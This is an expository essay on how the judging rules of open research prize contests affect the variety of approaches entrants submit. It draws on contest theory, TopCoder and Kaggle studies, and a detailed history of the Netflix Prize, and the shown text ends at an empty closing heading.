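# How judging rules in open research prize contests shape the ideas people submit

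## What is an open research prize contest, and which of its rules can change what people submit?

In an open research prize contest, a sponsor publishes a problem, lets anyone attempt it, and pays by a rule stated in advance. An early example is the Longitude Prize, which the British government offered in 1714 for a method of measuring longitude. More recent sponsors include NASA, private companies and charitable foundations. Challenge Works, which has run over 100 such contests, defines a challenge prize in its survey *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) as a reward for whoever solves a problem first or most effectively.

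Contests are one of several ways to pay for research. A grant pays for work before anyone knows how it will turn out, so the funder has to guess which applicant is most capable. A patent rewards a finished invention by giving the inventor an exclusive right to sell it for a fixed term, so the reward depends on what buyers will pay. A Nobel Prize also rewards finished work, but nobody specified that work beforehand, as the economist Heidi Williams notes in *Innovation inducement prizes*. These forms overlap, since most contests now let entrants keep their intellectual property.

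An open research prize contest sets a goal and leaves the method open, but its judging rule can still push most entrants toward the same method. The judging rule is everything the sponsor announces in advance that decides which entries win. An entrant who wants the money has to satisfy it, and some methods will do so with less effort than others. The usual case for contests, which Challenge Works also makes, is that leaving the method open attracts unusual people with a diversity of approaches. This seems incomplete because it leaves out the effect of the judging rule.

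An entry's approach is its basic idea for solving the problem, not its details. Entries that share a basic idea and would fail for the same reason form a family of approaches. The range of approaches in a contest depends on how many families people submit and how evenly the entries are spread across them. Convergence happens when many entrants independently arrive at the same family.

### The parts of a judging rule

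Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, followed a $10 million X PRIZE for highly efficient cars and divided prize design into specifications, incentives, qualification rules and the governance of the award. For the question of what people submit, a slightly different division is more useful:

- The test an entry must pass. The Ansari X Prize required a privately built spacecraft that could take three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres, two times in a fortnight.
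- The judge. In the commercial logo contests that Gross (2018) studied in *Creativity Under Fire*, the client who wants the logo picks the winner.
- Eligibility and disclosure conditions. Some business sponsors insist on controlling the rights to whatever entrants produce.
- The division of the purse. The logo contests are winner-takes-all, whereas a genomics contest that Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) describe in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* paid the top five entrants each week, from $500 down to $50.
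- What entrants learn while the contest runs. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, publishes a leaderboard, a table of scores that changes as new entries arrive.

Contests use very different tests to decide who wins. The Netflix Prize paid for a measured improvement in predicting film ratings. The Wolfskehl Prize rewarded the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 2022, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center ran the ELK contest, which paid for proposals that worked in a list of cases where earlier proposals fail. The National Academies' *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) separates contests that pay for reaching a fixed goal from those that pay for the best entry, and warns that choosing the best entry probably requires more complex and more subjective judging.

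A prize's requirements can also be so demanding that no approach meets them. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a diagnostic test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost less than 25 cents per use, and be usable by health workers with a primary education and no more than two hours of training. Nobody claimed the money, and Williams cites the view that the prize had too many requirements.

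Changing how entries are tested can also change who judges them. In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications the next year, but most of the payment depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and Whirlpool never collected. The sales requirement in effect made shoppers the final judges, so a design could meet every efficiency target and still lose if shoppers disliked its price.

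### How a rule affects the entries

A rule can affect the range of approaches by changing who enters, which approach an entrant picks, or whether the entrant later switches to another.

The genomics contest shows entry and choice changing together. Boudreau and Lakhani ran it on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, on behalf of Harvard Medical School researchers who wanted a fast and accurate algorithm for annotating gene sequences. They assigned the 733 people who signed up to three separate groups of about 245, at random but with matched skill levels. In one group all code stayed secret until the two weeks were over. In another, each program became visible to the whole group as soon as its author submitted it, and anyone could reuse it. (The third group switched from secrecy to openness after a week, and its results mostly fell in between.)

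In the secret group, 19 percent of people submitted something, compared with 14 percent in the open group. The secret group tried 27 distinct approaches and the open group tried 19. Part of that gap may be because the secret group submitted more programs, 319 against 99. Boudreau and Lakhani concede that they cannot entirely rule this out, though they also found that each participant in the open group tried fewer approaches, 1.67 on average against 1.96. Half of the open group's prize money went to people whose earlier code the leaders had drawn on, which cut the top prize for the best program from $500 to $250. The two groups' judging rules therefore differed in both disclosure and the division of the prize money.

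Who enters a contest matters, as well as how many people enter. Boudreau and Lakhani's *Innovation Experiments* (2015), a review of their field experiments, describes a NASA contest with over 1,000 software developers. Those who asked to compete alone, and did, worked 14.9 hours on average. Developers of matching skill whom the researchers assigned to solo competition without asking them worked 6.6 hours. Hours worked don't measure which approaches people take, but people bring the techniques they already know, so a rule that appeals to one kind of researcher probably brings in that kind of researcher's ideas.

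Aircraft designers pursued at least four distinct approaches to landing gear in parallel until retractable gear won out, and they have made incremental improvements to it since. A contest entrant likewise has to choose an approach and then improve one version of it, but under a deadline. A rule that pays for small measurable improvements plausibly favours entrants who choose quickly and start improving.

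Entrants can switch ideas in response to feedback or competition only if they learn about it while the contest is open. The logo contests that Gross studied attract about 35 designers and 100 designs on average, and clients can rate designs from one to five stars before the contest closes. Gross found that designers who received their first five-star rating tended to follow it with a near replica of the same design. High-quality competition reduced this effect by half or more, and designers went back to trying new ideas, but under heavy competition they tended to give up. Entrants can't respond in these ways if they submit only once and hear nothing until the sponsor announces the prizes.

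### Measuring the range of approaches

The most direct method is to have experts read every entry and sort it. For the genomics contest, three experts with doctorates identified ten basic techniques across the 654 programs and noted which ones each program used. Each distinct combination of techniques counted as one approach, and there were 56. Boudreau and Lakhani also measured how unevenly the entries were spread across approaches, using the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each approach's share of entries. The index was 0.099 in the secret group and 0.149 in the open group. Ten equally popular approaches would give 0.1, and seven would give about 0.143.

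The count depends on how finely the experts sort, which is a weakness of this method. Two of the ten techniques are low-level tricks for processing many characters at once. Programs that differ only in one of these tricks get different strings, even though they share a basic idea and would presumably fail on the same inputs. The number of families is therefore almost certainly lower than 56. *Innovation Experiments* puts the figure for the same contest at 89. Whatever the reason for the difference, it is safer to use counts like these to compare groups that the same people coded in the same way than to treat them as absolute numbers.

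An easier option is to ask judges how novel each entry is. Gross notes that experiments on creativity often let judges apply their own definitions, and that their scores then agree poorly. Gross also recruited professional designers to re-rate five-star logos. They gave the more original logos higher marks on average, but also disagreed more about them. Novelty scores also describe only one entry at a time, so a judge can rate twenty entries as novel even if they all rest on the same new idea.

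Software can instead compare entries with one another, and can do so for thousands of them. Here the difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, took 61,565 public programs from 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026 and measured similarity in two ways. One measure compared the literal wording of the code. The other used an embedding model, which turns each program into a list of numbers so that programs doing similar things end up close together. Burtch checked both on 25 artificial programs that combined five methods with five styles of naming variables:

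| Pair of programs | Average distance, embedding | Average distance, wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Different method, same names | 0.27 | 0.10 |

For each real contest Burtch then calculated the average distance between entries, and also an "effective rank", roughly the number of independent directions in which the entries vary. If *p*ₖ is the share of the variation along direction *k*, the effective rank is exp(−Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ), so entries that vary equally along ten directions score 10. (Larger samples score higher by chance, so Burtch drew 50 entries from every contest.)

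After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, entries became steadily more alike in wording, but the trend for approach did not change significantly. Someone who measured only wording would have reported convergence. Contests with more AI-written code comments also had slightly closer entries on the embedding measure of approach, though the effect was about half as large as for wording. Burtch acknowledges that other ways of representing code might give different results. Even a well-chosen distance measure does not identify the idea that two entries share.

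### The missing entries

All of these methods need the entries, and most contests never publish the losing ones. Often the winners are all that anyone can see.

Kaggle contests are much better documented than most, but entrants choose what to publish. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) draws on 4,419 solution write-ups, most of which concentrate on what worked in the end. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026) covers only publicly documented solutions from 42 language contests. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) follows how people's solutions develop over time, so it includes only entrants with at least eight scored public submissions, and three of its ten contests did not have enough such entrants. Someone who tried something odd, scored badly and left would probably be missing from all three papers. Burtch found no significant change in publication rates around the release of ChatGPT, which is reassuring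 for comparisons over time, but people who never publish are still missing from the data.

Older prizes are even less well documented. *Inventing Prizes*, a historical survey, calls the Longitude Prize and other favourite anecdotes "potentially misleading case studies".

A contest's winners can be more or less varied than its submissions. Suppose a contest receives 200 entries from 20 families of ideas, and the test favours one family. The five winning write-ups will look nearly identical, and a reader might conclude that the rule led everyone to submit similar ideas, when it only selected similar entries from a varied field. Conversely, a sponsor who pays for the best entry of each kind could announce five very different winners even if 190 of the 200 entries share one idea. A sponsor whose winners are too similar can look for other ideas among the losing entries, but this helps little if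 the submissions were also similar.

### Breadth or depth

A funder should not necessarily want a wide range of approaches. In the genomics contest, the open group had fewer participants and tried fewer approaches than the secret group, but it produced the best program, with a top score of 100 against 71. If the funder already knows roughly which family of approaches contains the answer, having many people refine it is a good use of the prize money, and much of the effort spent on other approaches is wasted. Boudreau and Lakhani caution that the open group's better performance is not a general finding. When many different approaches might work and nobody knows which is best, entrants who can see each other's work may settle early on an inferior one.

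Varied entries also give some protection against everyone making the same mistake. Kaggle calculates its public leaderboard on one part of the test data and the final ranking on a hidden part. Across 129 contests, Burtch found that severe collective drops in score from the public leaderboard to the final ranking were about twice as common where entries were most alike, although the typical contest with similar entries did no worse than the typical varied one. This is a correlation, and differences between the tasks could explain it.

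The case for breadth looks stronger in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Researchers disagree about which approaches will work, and they have no agreed test for many proposals. This also makes it hard to write a judging rule. Williams reports widespread agreement that prizes typically cannot support basic research, because the sponsor has to define the desired result before anyone has found it.

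## Why would contestants crowd onto one approach, according to contest theory?

Contest theory is the branch of economics that models how people compete for prizes. Most of it concerns how hard entrants work. A smaller part studies which approach they choose, and its main result is that sensible entrants may all pick the same one even when the sponsor would do better if they chose different ones.

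### An example with two approaches

Suppose a funder offers a prize P, and two entrants each choose between two approaches. Approach A works with probability 0.5 and approach B works with probability 0.3, independently of each other. If the entrants choose the same approach, they succeed or fail together. If both succeed, they split the prize.

If both entrants choose A, each can expect to win 0.5 × P/2 = 0.25P. An entrant who switches to B gets the whole prize if B works and A fails, and half of it if both work, for an expected 0.3 × (0.5 × P + 0.5 × P/2) = 0.225P. Switching lowers an entrant's expected winnings, so both stay on A. The second entrant on A doesn't raise the funder's chance of getting a solution, which stays at 0.5. With one entrant on each approach, that chance would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, because the funder would go without a solution only if both approaches failed.

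Now suppose the funder pays P/2 for each approach that works, and entrants who used the same approach share that payment.

| | One prize P, split between successful entrants | P/2 for each successful approach |
|---|---|---|
| Each entrant expects, if both choose A | 0.25P | 0.125P |
| An entrant who switches to B expects | 0.225P | 0.15P |
| Result | Both choose A | One on each approach |
| Chance that the funder gets a solution | 0.5 | 0.65 |
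| Expected payout | 0.5P | 0.4P |

Under payment per approach, the funder gets a solution more often and pays less, but the example's numbers favour that rule. If A works with probability *a* and B with probability *b*, the two entrants spread out under a single prize when *b* is above *a*/(2 − *a*), and under payment per approach when *b* is above *a*/2. With *a* at 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.33 and 0.25, so changing the rule only matters if *b* lies between them. If *b* were 0.2, both entrants would choose A under either rule, even though having one on each would raise the funder's chance of getting a solution from 0.5 to 0.6. To get an entrant to choose B, the funder would have to pay more for B than for A.

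Crowding also depends on the number of entrants. If two entrants have already chosen A, a third expects to win 0.167P by joining them and 0.2P by trying B, so the third picks B even under the single prize.

The example holds effort fixed, but payment per approach offers entrants less. The person working on B expects 0.15P, whereas each person expected 0.25P under the single prize. If taking part costs 0.2P, only one person enters and chooses A, so the funder again has a 0.5 chance of success, though the expected payout is half what it was under the single prize.

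Judges also have to name the approaches in advance. If they define them too narrowly, two versions of A can each collect P/2, and different ideas have to share one payment if the definitions are too broad. An approach that nobody listed has no payment, which is a serious drawback for a funder running a contest to find ideas it hasn't thought of.

### Paying for a large lead

Letina and Schmutzler (2019), in *Inducing Variety*, describe a rule that encourages different approaches without any list of them. In their model a buyer wants an innovation and two suppliers compete to provide it. Each supplier picks an approach, which is a point *v* on a line from 0 to 1. The ideal approach *s* is somewhere on the same line. Nobody knows where, but everyone agrees on how likely each location is, and no location is more likely than the middle. Quality falls with distance from the ideal:

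*q* = *M* − *b*|*v* − *s*|

Here *M* is the quality of a perfect choice and *b* is how quickly quality drops. All approaches cost the same to try. Suppliers close together on the line do well or badly together, much like two entrants on approach A.

If the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best positions for the two suppliers are 0.25 and 0.75. The nearer supplier is then 0.125 away from the ideal on average, compared with 0.25 if both are in the middle.

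A fixed prize for the better innovation draws both suppliers to the same approach. Suppose they start at 0.25 and 0.75, so each wins half the time. If the supplier at 0.25 moves to 0.35, it wins whenever the ideal is below 0.55. Each supplier cares only about how often it wins, because the prize is the same whatever the winning margin. The only stable outcome is for both to choose 0.5. Letina and Schmutzler note that the same logic puts competing shops with fixed prices next to each other in Harold Hotelling's 1929 model.

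The proposed alternative is a bonus tournament. The buyer announces a low price and a high price. The suppliers do their research, everyone sees the quality of both innovations, and each supplier then asks for one of the two prices. The buyer takes the offer with the greatest value after subtracting its price. A supplier can therefore get the high price only if its lead in quality is at least as large as the gap between the prices.

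In the evenly spread case, the buyer can set the low price at zero and the high price at *b*/2. A supplier at 0.25 facing a rival at 0.75 has a lead of *b*/2 whenever the ideal is at 0.25 or below, which happens a quarter of the time. If it moved towards the middle, it would win more often, but its lead would never be large enough to earn the high price. The suppliers therefore stay apart. By changing the gap between the prices, the buyer can get almost any amount of variety.

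The low price can be above zero, but if it is larger than the bonus on top of it, a supplier in this example does better by moving next to its rival and winning the low price more often. A sponsor who added a small margin bonus to a large conventional prize would probably see little change.

If research is cheap, the buyer prefers to pay less and accept less than the best possible spread of approaches, because the bonuses needed for that spread leave suppliers with a profit. An auction in which suppliers can name any price also produces the best spread, but it generally costs the buyer more. When research is cheap enough, the buyer even prefers the fixed prize, which produces no variety, to that auction.

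The result for fixed prizes depends on suppliers sharing the same beliefs about which approach is promising. Letina and Schmutzler acknowledge that real suppliers are likely to disagree, and that some variety would then appear even under a fixed prize. This is probably the most important qualification for a field as divided as AI alignment. A fixed prize also produces some variety when there are more than three suppliers, though still less than the best amount.

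Differences in how hard the approaches are to try have the opposite effect. If the middle approach is much easier to try than the others, no contest in the model produces variety. Researchers who already have code for one method and experience with it plausibly face such a difference.

Letina and Schmutzler suggest that organizers pay a bonus whenever the winner beats the runner-up by a large enough margin, though they knew of no contest that did so. Judges would not need to sort entries by approach, but they would need a measure of quality on which the size of the lead is meaningful. The model also assumes that suppliers are equally capable. In a real contest, a very skilled entrant could win by a wide margin using the same approach as everyone else, and the bonus would then reward skill rather than a different approach.

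### Whether more entrants help

In older economic models, a sponsor who wants more approaches should not try to get them by attracting more people, because each additional rival lowers everyone's chance of winning and so their reason to work hard. In some of these models, the ideal number of entrants is two.

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argue that this advice overlooks what sponsors want. The manager of a sales team wants good results from everybody, whereas the sponsor of a research contest may need only one outstanding entry. In their model, the quality of an entry depends on the entrant's expertise, effort and luck, and the balance between these depends on the problem:

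- In expertise-based projects, such as adapting an existing manufacturing process to a new site, knowledge and effort determine the result.
- In ideation projects, such as designing a logo, entrants can't predict the sponsor's taste.
- In trial-and-error projects, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, the goal is clear but entrants have to test candidates to learn what works.

In all three kinds of project, effort per entrant falls as the field grows. For ideation projects it is proportional to (*n* − 1)/*n*², where *n* is the number of entrants, so each entrant in a field of ten puts in 36 percent as much effort as each entrant in a field of two. For trial-and-error projects, each entrant runs fewer experiments, but the total number still rises in proportion to (*n* − 1)/*n*. This fraction is 0.5 for two entrants, 0.9 for ten, and always below 1, so most of the gain comes from the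 first few entrants.

If the sponsor cares only about the best entry, open entry is always optimal for ideation and trial-and-error projects, and it is optimal for expertise-based projects if expertise varies enough from person to person. If the sponsor cares about the average entry instead, open entry is not optimal for any of these three project types.

Terwiesch and Xu describe the benefit of a large field as a more diverse set of solutions. Their model assumes that every new entrant adds diversity, because each gets an independent random draw instead of choosing an approach. In the two-approach example, by contrast, a hundred people on A would give the funder the same chance of success as one.

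In Erat and Krishnan's model (*Managing Delegated Search Over Design Spaces*, 2012), entrants choose where to search and cluster in particular regions of the space of possible designs. Adding entrants broadens the search, but the breadth grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 entrants to 1,000 would add no more breadth than going from 10 to 100.

The genomics contest doesn't obviously fit this pattern. About 40 percent more people submitted programs in the secret group than in the open group, and they tried about 40 percent more approaches. But the two groups worked under different rules, and a logarithmic relationship would be hard to detect over such a small range.

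Entrants will also avoid a popular approach if they expect to lose enough by fighting over the reward with others who chose it. In *Search duplication in research and design spaces*, Konrad (2014) considers people with the same design who have to fight over the reward, for example by lobbying or at the patent office. This fighting can restore the efficient spread of approaches. In the two-approach example, two successful entrants on A would need to waste only a little over 10 percent of the prize fighting each other before B became the better choice. A sponsor presumably doesn't want to encourage lobbying or bribery, but can get a similar effect by paying a fixed amount per approach, which makes people with the same idea compete for a smaller sum.

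### How long entrants keep looking

Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, model entrants who try ideas one at a time, at cost *c* per attempt, and decide when to stop and submit. The best submission wins a prize *W*. With *N* entrants and no limit on attempts, each entrant stops at the first idea in the top *Nc*/*W* of the distribution.

If the prize is $100,000 and each attempt costs $1,000, two entrants each keep searching until they find an idea in the top 2 percent, while 50 entrants each accept anything in the top half. The total number of attempts averages 100 in both cases, because total spending on search always equals the prize. Adding entrants therefore doesn't increase the total amount of search, and the best number of entrants is two.

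Most contests have a deadline, which limits the number of attempts and changes the result. When attempts take few resources, another rival makes everyone more selective, because an ordinary idea is now less likely to win. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that Taylor's 1995 model of research tournaments, one of the standard arguments for small contests, mistakenly omits the term that produces this effect. In very large fields, discouragement still outweighs the effect. Larger fields are best when attempts are limited and a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, which is how many people would describe research on a hard open problem.

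This makes the case against open entry weaker than it looked in the 1990s. But it doesn't show that open entry brings in different approaches, because the attempts are again independent draws from a single distribution.

### The evidence from TopCoder

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested the effect of additional rivals using data from TopCoder's regular programming contests between 2001 and 2007. TopCoder divided the entrants, often several hundred, into virtual rooms of at most 20. Every room got the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, and entrants competed mainly against others in their room. Software scored the programs on correctness and speed.

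Most rooms held between 15 and 20 people. Sizes varied because entrants don't arrive in multiples of 20 and some who registered never turned up. This variation had little to do with the problems, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for entrants' skill. They had 9,661 observations covering 645 problems.

They also had a measure of uncertainty. TopCoder labelled each problem with one or more of 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry or graph theory. Problems in a single area usually have a standard method. In one of these, contestants had to work out how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. Problems that combine areas are less predictable. One on basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people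 who opened it submitted a working solution. A participant wrote afterwards that "almost everybody solved it differently".

| Change in points with one more rival | Average score in the room | Top score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| Problems in one area | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems combining several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283, so five extra rivals would lower it by around 8 percent. Across all problems, the fall in the top score is too small to distinguish from zero. These results roughly fit Terwiesch and Xu's argument that people do worse individually when they have more rivals, but a larger group has more chances of producing one excellent entry, which matters more when the problem is uncertain.

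The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the gain of 2.2 points is less reliable. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way. The safer conclusion is that extra rivals lower the top score on routine problems but do not appear to lower it on uncertain ones.

Boudreau and colleagues measured scores and did not sort the programs by approach. Their results are consistent with the idea that extra contestants use the same method as everyone else on routine problems but may try something new on uncertain ones. The results are also consistent with everyone using the same approach and some people executing it better. The exercise lasted only 75 minutes, so it provides little evidence about contests that last months, where people have time to develop an unfamiliar idea.

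### Effort and variety can come apart

Most contest theory is about effort, so a sponsor who follows its advice may get hard work on a narrow set of ideas. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, studies competitions with very many entrants, such as university admissions and research funding. If the sponsor wants the most total effort and can measure performance accurately, the best rule is to set a minimum standard and draw lots among everyone who meets it. The lottery attracts people who would stay out of a contest that rewarded only the very best. If measurement is noisier, giving the prizes to the top performers works better. The British Academy already uses such a lottery for some of its grants.

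An entrant who doesn't mind risk values a lottery for a prize as much as an equal share of it. The single prize in the two-approach example is therefore equivalent to a minimum standard with a lottery among the entries that meet it, and both entrants in that example chose A. In Valvassori Bolgè's model, entrants choose only how hard to work, so the advice may be right about effort without reducing the crowding.

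### Predictions that contest data can test

The most testable prediction is that shared beliefs cause crowding. Kaggle's public leaderboard gives all entrants the same evidence about what is working, whereas entrants in a contest without interim scores must rely on their own judgement. If Letina and Schmutzler are right, entries should be more alike where the evidence is shared. Such comparisons need care, because seeing rivals' results also affects whether people keep working. Halac, Kartik and Liu find that hiding results and sharing the prize equally can be the best design for that reason.

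Models disagree about the effect of dividing the purse into several prizes. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, dividing it by rank does not change how people search, as long as last place gets nothing. In Letina and Schmutzler's model, adding a second fixed prize increases duplication when there are more than three suppliers. Neither result covers prizes reserved for different kinds of idea, which are closer to the payment per approach in the worked example. Kireyev (2019), in *Markets for Ideas*, also notes that the predicted effect of extra prizes depends on how much entrants differ in ability.

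The logarithmic growth in breadth could be tested, but only with all the entries from many contests of different sizes, sorted consistently by approach. The bonus for a large winning margin is harder to assess. Until a sponsor tries one, the evidence for it is a mathematical model with two suppliers.

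## What happens when judges reward a single measured score?

A score rule ranks entries by one number that software calculates on test data, so nobody has to decide whether an idea is original or even sensible. The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, provides unusually good evidence of how this affects entries, because winners had to publish their methods and several losing teams published theirs voluntarily.

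### The rules of the Netflix Prize

Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its recommendation system, Cinematch, predicted the one-to-five-star rating a customer would give each film. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) explains that researchers had published many other prediction methods but had tested them on only a few million ratings. Netflix had far more ratings, and its small team would have needed a long time to try all the methods at that scale. The chief executive, Reed Hastings, suggested a contest. Netflix (2006) wrote in the official rules that it was curious about "interesting alternative approaches" it had not tried, so it wanted variety as well as accuracy.

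Contestants could download 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films and TV series. They then had to predict another 2.8 million ratings, which Netflix withheld. Software scored the predictions by their root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)² )

Here *p*ᵢ is a predicted rating, *r*ᵢ is the customer's actual rating, and *n* is the number of ratings. Suppose a customer gives four films 4, 2, 5 and 3 stars, and a model predicts 5, 2, 4 and 3. The errors are 1, 0, −1 and 0, their squares average 0.5, and the RMSE is √0.5, or about 0.71. A lower RMSE is better. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the RMSE more than several small errors with the same total size.

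Cinematch scored 0.9525. The $1 million Grand Prize required an error at least 10 percent lower, which meant 0.8572 or less.

Netflix randomly split the withheld ratings into two halves and did not reveal which ratings were in which. A public leaderboard showed each team's score on the "quiz" half, but the prize depended on the "test" half. Contestants say they could submit only once a day, which limited how much they could learn about the hidden ratings by trial and error.

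Netflix also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year for the best score, provided it was at least 1 percent better than the previous winner's. To collect either prize, a team had to license its method to Netflix and describe it in enough detail for another programmer to reproduce it. Netflix then published the description. Once a team passed the 10 percent mark, everyone had 30 more days to submit something better. If two teams tied, the earlier submission won.

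Human judges had very little to do. They checked only that the winning algorithm could reasonably have produced the predictions.

### How matrix factorization spread

Thousands of teams signed up within days. One of the oldest methods they could use was nearest neighbours, which predicts a customer's rating of a film such as *Saving Private Ryan* from that customer's ratings of similar films. Two films count as similar if the same people tend to give them similar ratings.

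In December 2006 Brandyn Webb, a programmer who used the name Simon Funk, published a different method, matrix factorization, on his website. It gives every film and every customer a short list of numbers. Suppose there are two numbers, for action and comedy. A film might have 0.9 and 0.1, and a customer who loves action but dislikes comedy might have 1.0 and −0.5. The model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results (0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85), so it predicts that this customer will rate the film 0.85 stars above average. In practice, nobody chooses what the numbers mean. The program adjusts them until they fit the known ratings, and some turn out to have an obvious meaning. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), a contestant's account, describes one number that put the *American Pie* films at one end and *Citizen Kane* at the other.

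In *Interview with Simon Funk* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2007), Funk said he had expected only to match Netflix's own baseline, but he jumped to fourth place. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) gives his score on the quiz set as 0.8914, about 6.3 percent better than Cinematch, so his simple method had achieved more than half the improvement needed for the Grand Prize.

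Other people began to build on Funk's method. Green (2008), in *Netflix Prize*, noticed that its predictions were too low for low ratings and too high for high ones, and added a correction. According to Sill, matrix factorization eventually became the leading technique in the contest. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2007), in *Simon Funk*, noted that only one other top contestant had described a method by then, so Funk's openness was unusual and probably sped up the convergence on matrix factorization.

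The third successful method was the restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. Feuerverger and colleagues suggest that matrix factorization underlies most of what worked, though they admit they are oversimplifying to provoke. The output of matrix factorization can define which films are neighbours, and a restricted Boltzmann machine has a similar internal structure. But the three methods made different mistakes, so it still makes sense to treat them as separate families.

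Netflix's rules let contestants use outside information about films, such as cast lists, but none of the top teams did. They had tried it, and it didn't lower the error, perhaps because the 100 million ratings already contained most of what a cast list could add. Outside information is more useful for a new film that nobody has rated. The music service Pandora, for example, employs musicians to classify songs, so it can recommend a song that has no listeners yet. Every film in Netflix's test already had ratings, so handling new films well wouldn't have improved a team's score.

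### Why blending lowers the error

Most leading teams soon stopped relying on one model and began to blend several, which in the simplest case means averaging their predictions. Here is the earlier example with a second model added:

| Film | Actual rating | Model A | Model B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
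| RMSE | | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Neither model is better than the other, but they go wrong on different films, so averaging halves each error. If B had made the same predictions as A, averaging would have changed nothing. For any two models, the mean squared error (the RMSE before taking the square root) of their average is

MSE(average) = (MSE(A) + MSE(B))/2 − *D*/4

where *D* is the average squared gap between their predictions. In the table this is 0.5 − 1/4 = 0.25. The more two equally good models disagree, the more a team gains by combining them. *Netflix finishes (and starts)*, a report from the prize ceremony, makes the same point about squared error in general and describes it as a tool for social engineering, since it gave contestants a reason to work together.

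A team from AT&T Labs called BellKor won the first Progress Prize in 2007 with a blend of 107 sets of predictions, which was 8.43 percent better than Cinematch. Many of the sets came from the same method with different settings, and very few sets produced most of the gain. A blend of just three had an RMSE of 0.8793, about 7.6 percent better than Cinematch. Algorithms Analyzed's *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008) quotes the team's advice to concentrate on substantially different approaches instead of refining one technique.

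Blending also made weak models useful. Sill describes one that predicted ratings using only the day of the week. It performed horribly alone, but people gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays, and adding the model helped if the others in the blend had missed this pattern. Nearest-neighbour methods stayed in use for a similar reason. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, report that matrix factorization easily beat them in speed and accuracy, but that they worked very well as part of a blend. The team eventually trained each new model to improve its existing blend, even when this made the model less accurate alone.

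Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a professor at Caltech, set the Netflix problem as a class project. He worried that every group would choose the technique that looked most promising, so he graded each group on how much its algorithm improved a blend of the whole class's work. The blend beat Cinematch by about 6 percent. When he taught the course again without blending, one student working alone reached 6.1 percent. By then the contest was over and much better methods were public, so comparing the two results is a poor test of the grading rule.

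Abu-Mostafa's grading rule avoids a problem with paying per approach, which is that judges have to list the approaches in advance. A group that copied another group would have added very little to the blend and earned a low grade, without anyone having to define what counted as a different idea. Some contestants invented a similar arrangement. The Grand Prize Team invited anyone who could improve its score to join, and promised new members two-thirds of any winnings, divided in proportion to their improvements. Lowering the team's RMSE by 0.0001 was worth about $7,000.

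### How the entries grew alike

Netflix paid for the best blend, not for contributions to a shared one, so teams with different models had a strong reason to merge. In the last two days of the first year, the teams in fifth and sixth place merged and took second, and then two more of BellKor's rivals merged and briefly tied with it. BellKor merged with BigChaos, a pair of Austrian graduate students, and won the 2008 Progress Prize.

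Published methods also made the teams more alike. When Sill entered in 2008, he started by trying to reproduce BellKor's prize-winning paper. He later judged that his team's final entry contained more of BellKor's original work than BellKor's entry contained of his team's, because BellKor had been required to publish twice. It is therefore hard to attribute the convergence to the score alone. A contest with the same score but no publication requirement might have stayed more varied, as the secret group did in the genomics contest.

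On 26 June 2009, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of BellKor, BigChaos and a Quebec pair called Pragmatic Theory, passed the 10 percent mark, which started the final 30 days. The Grand Prize Team joined another coalition to form The Ensemble, which had 30 members, and kept the merger secret until the last weekend. BellKor's members decided that even an accurate and original new model was unlikely to make a difference so late, so they worked on better ways of blending models. Their final entry combined about 800 models, and Sill describes The Ensemble's entry as a blend of blends of blends of blends.

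BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos and The Ensemble both scored 0.8567 on the test half, a 10.06 percent improvement. Their scores to six decimal places were 0.856704 and 0.856714, but only the first four places counted under the rules. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the million dollars because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

Feuerverger and colleagues report that an equal blend of the two entries scores 0.8555. Putting the three scores into the formula above gives a typical gap of about 0.09 stars between the two teams' predictions for the same rating, roughly a tenth of their typical error. Netflix would therefore have gained very little accuracy by paying for both. The small gap doesn't prove that the teams shared the same ideas, because both were probably close to the limit of what anyone could predict from this data, and any two methods that good would have to agree on most ratings.

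### What Netflix used

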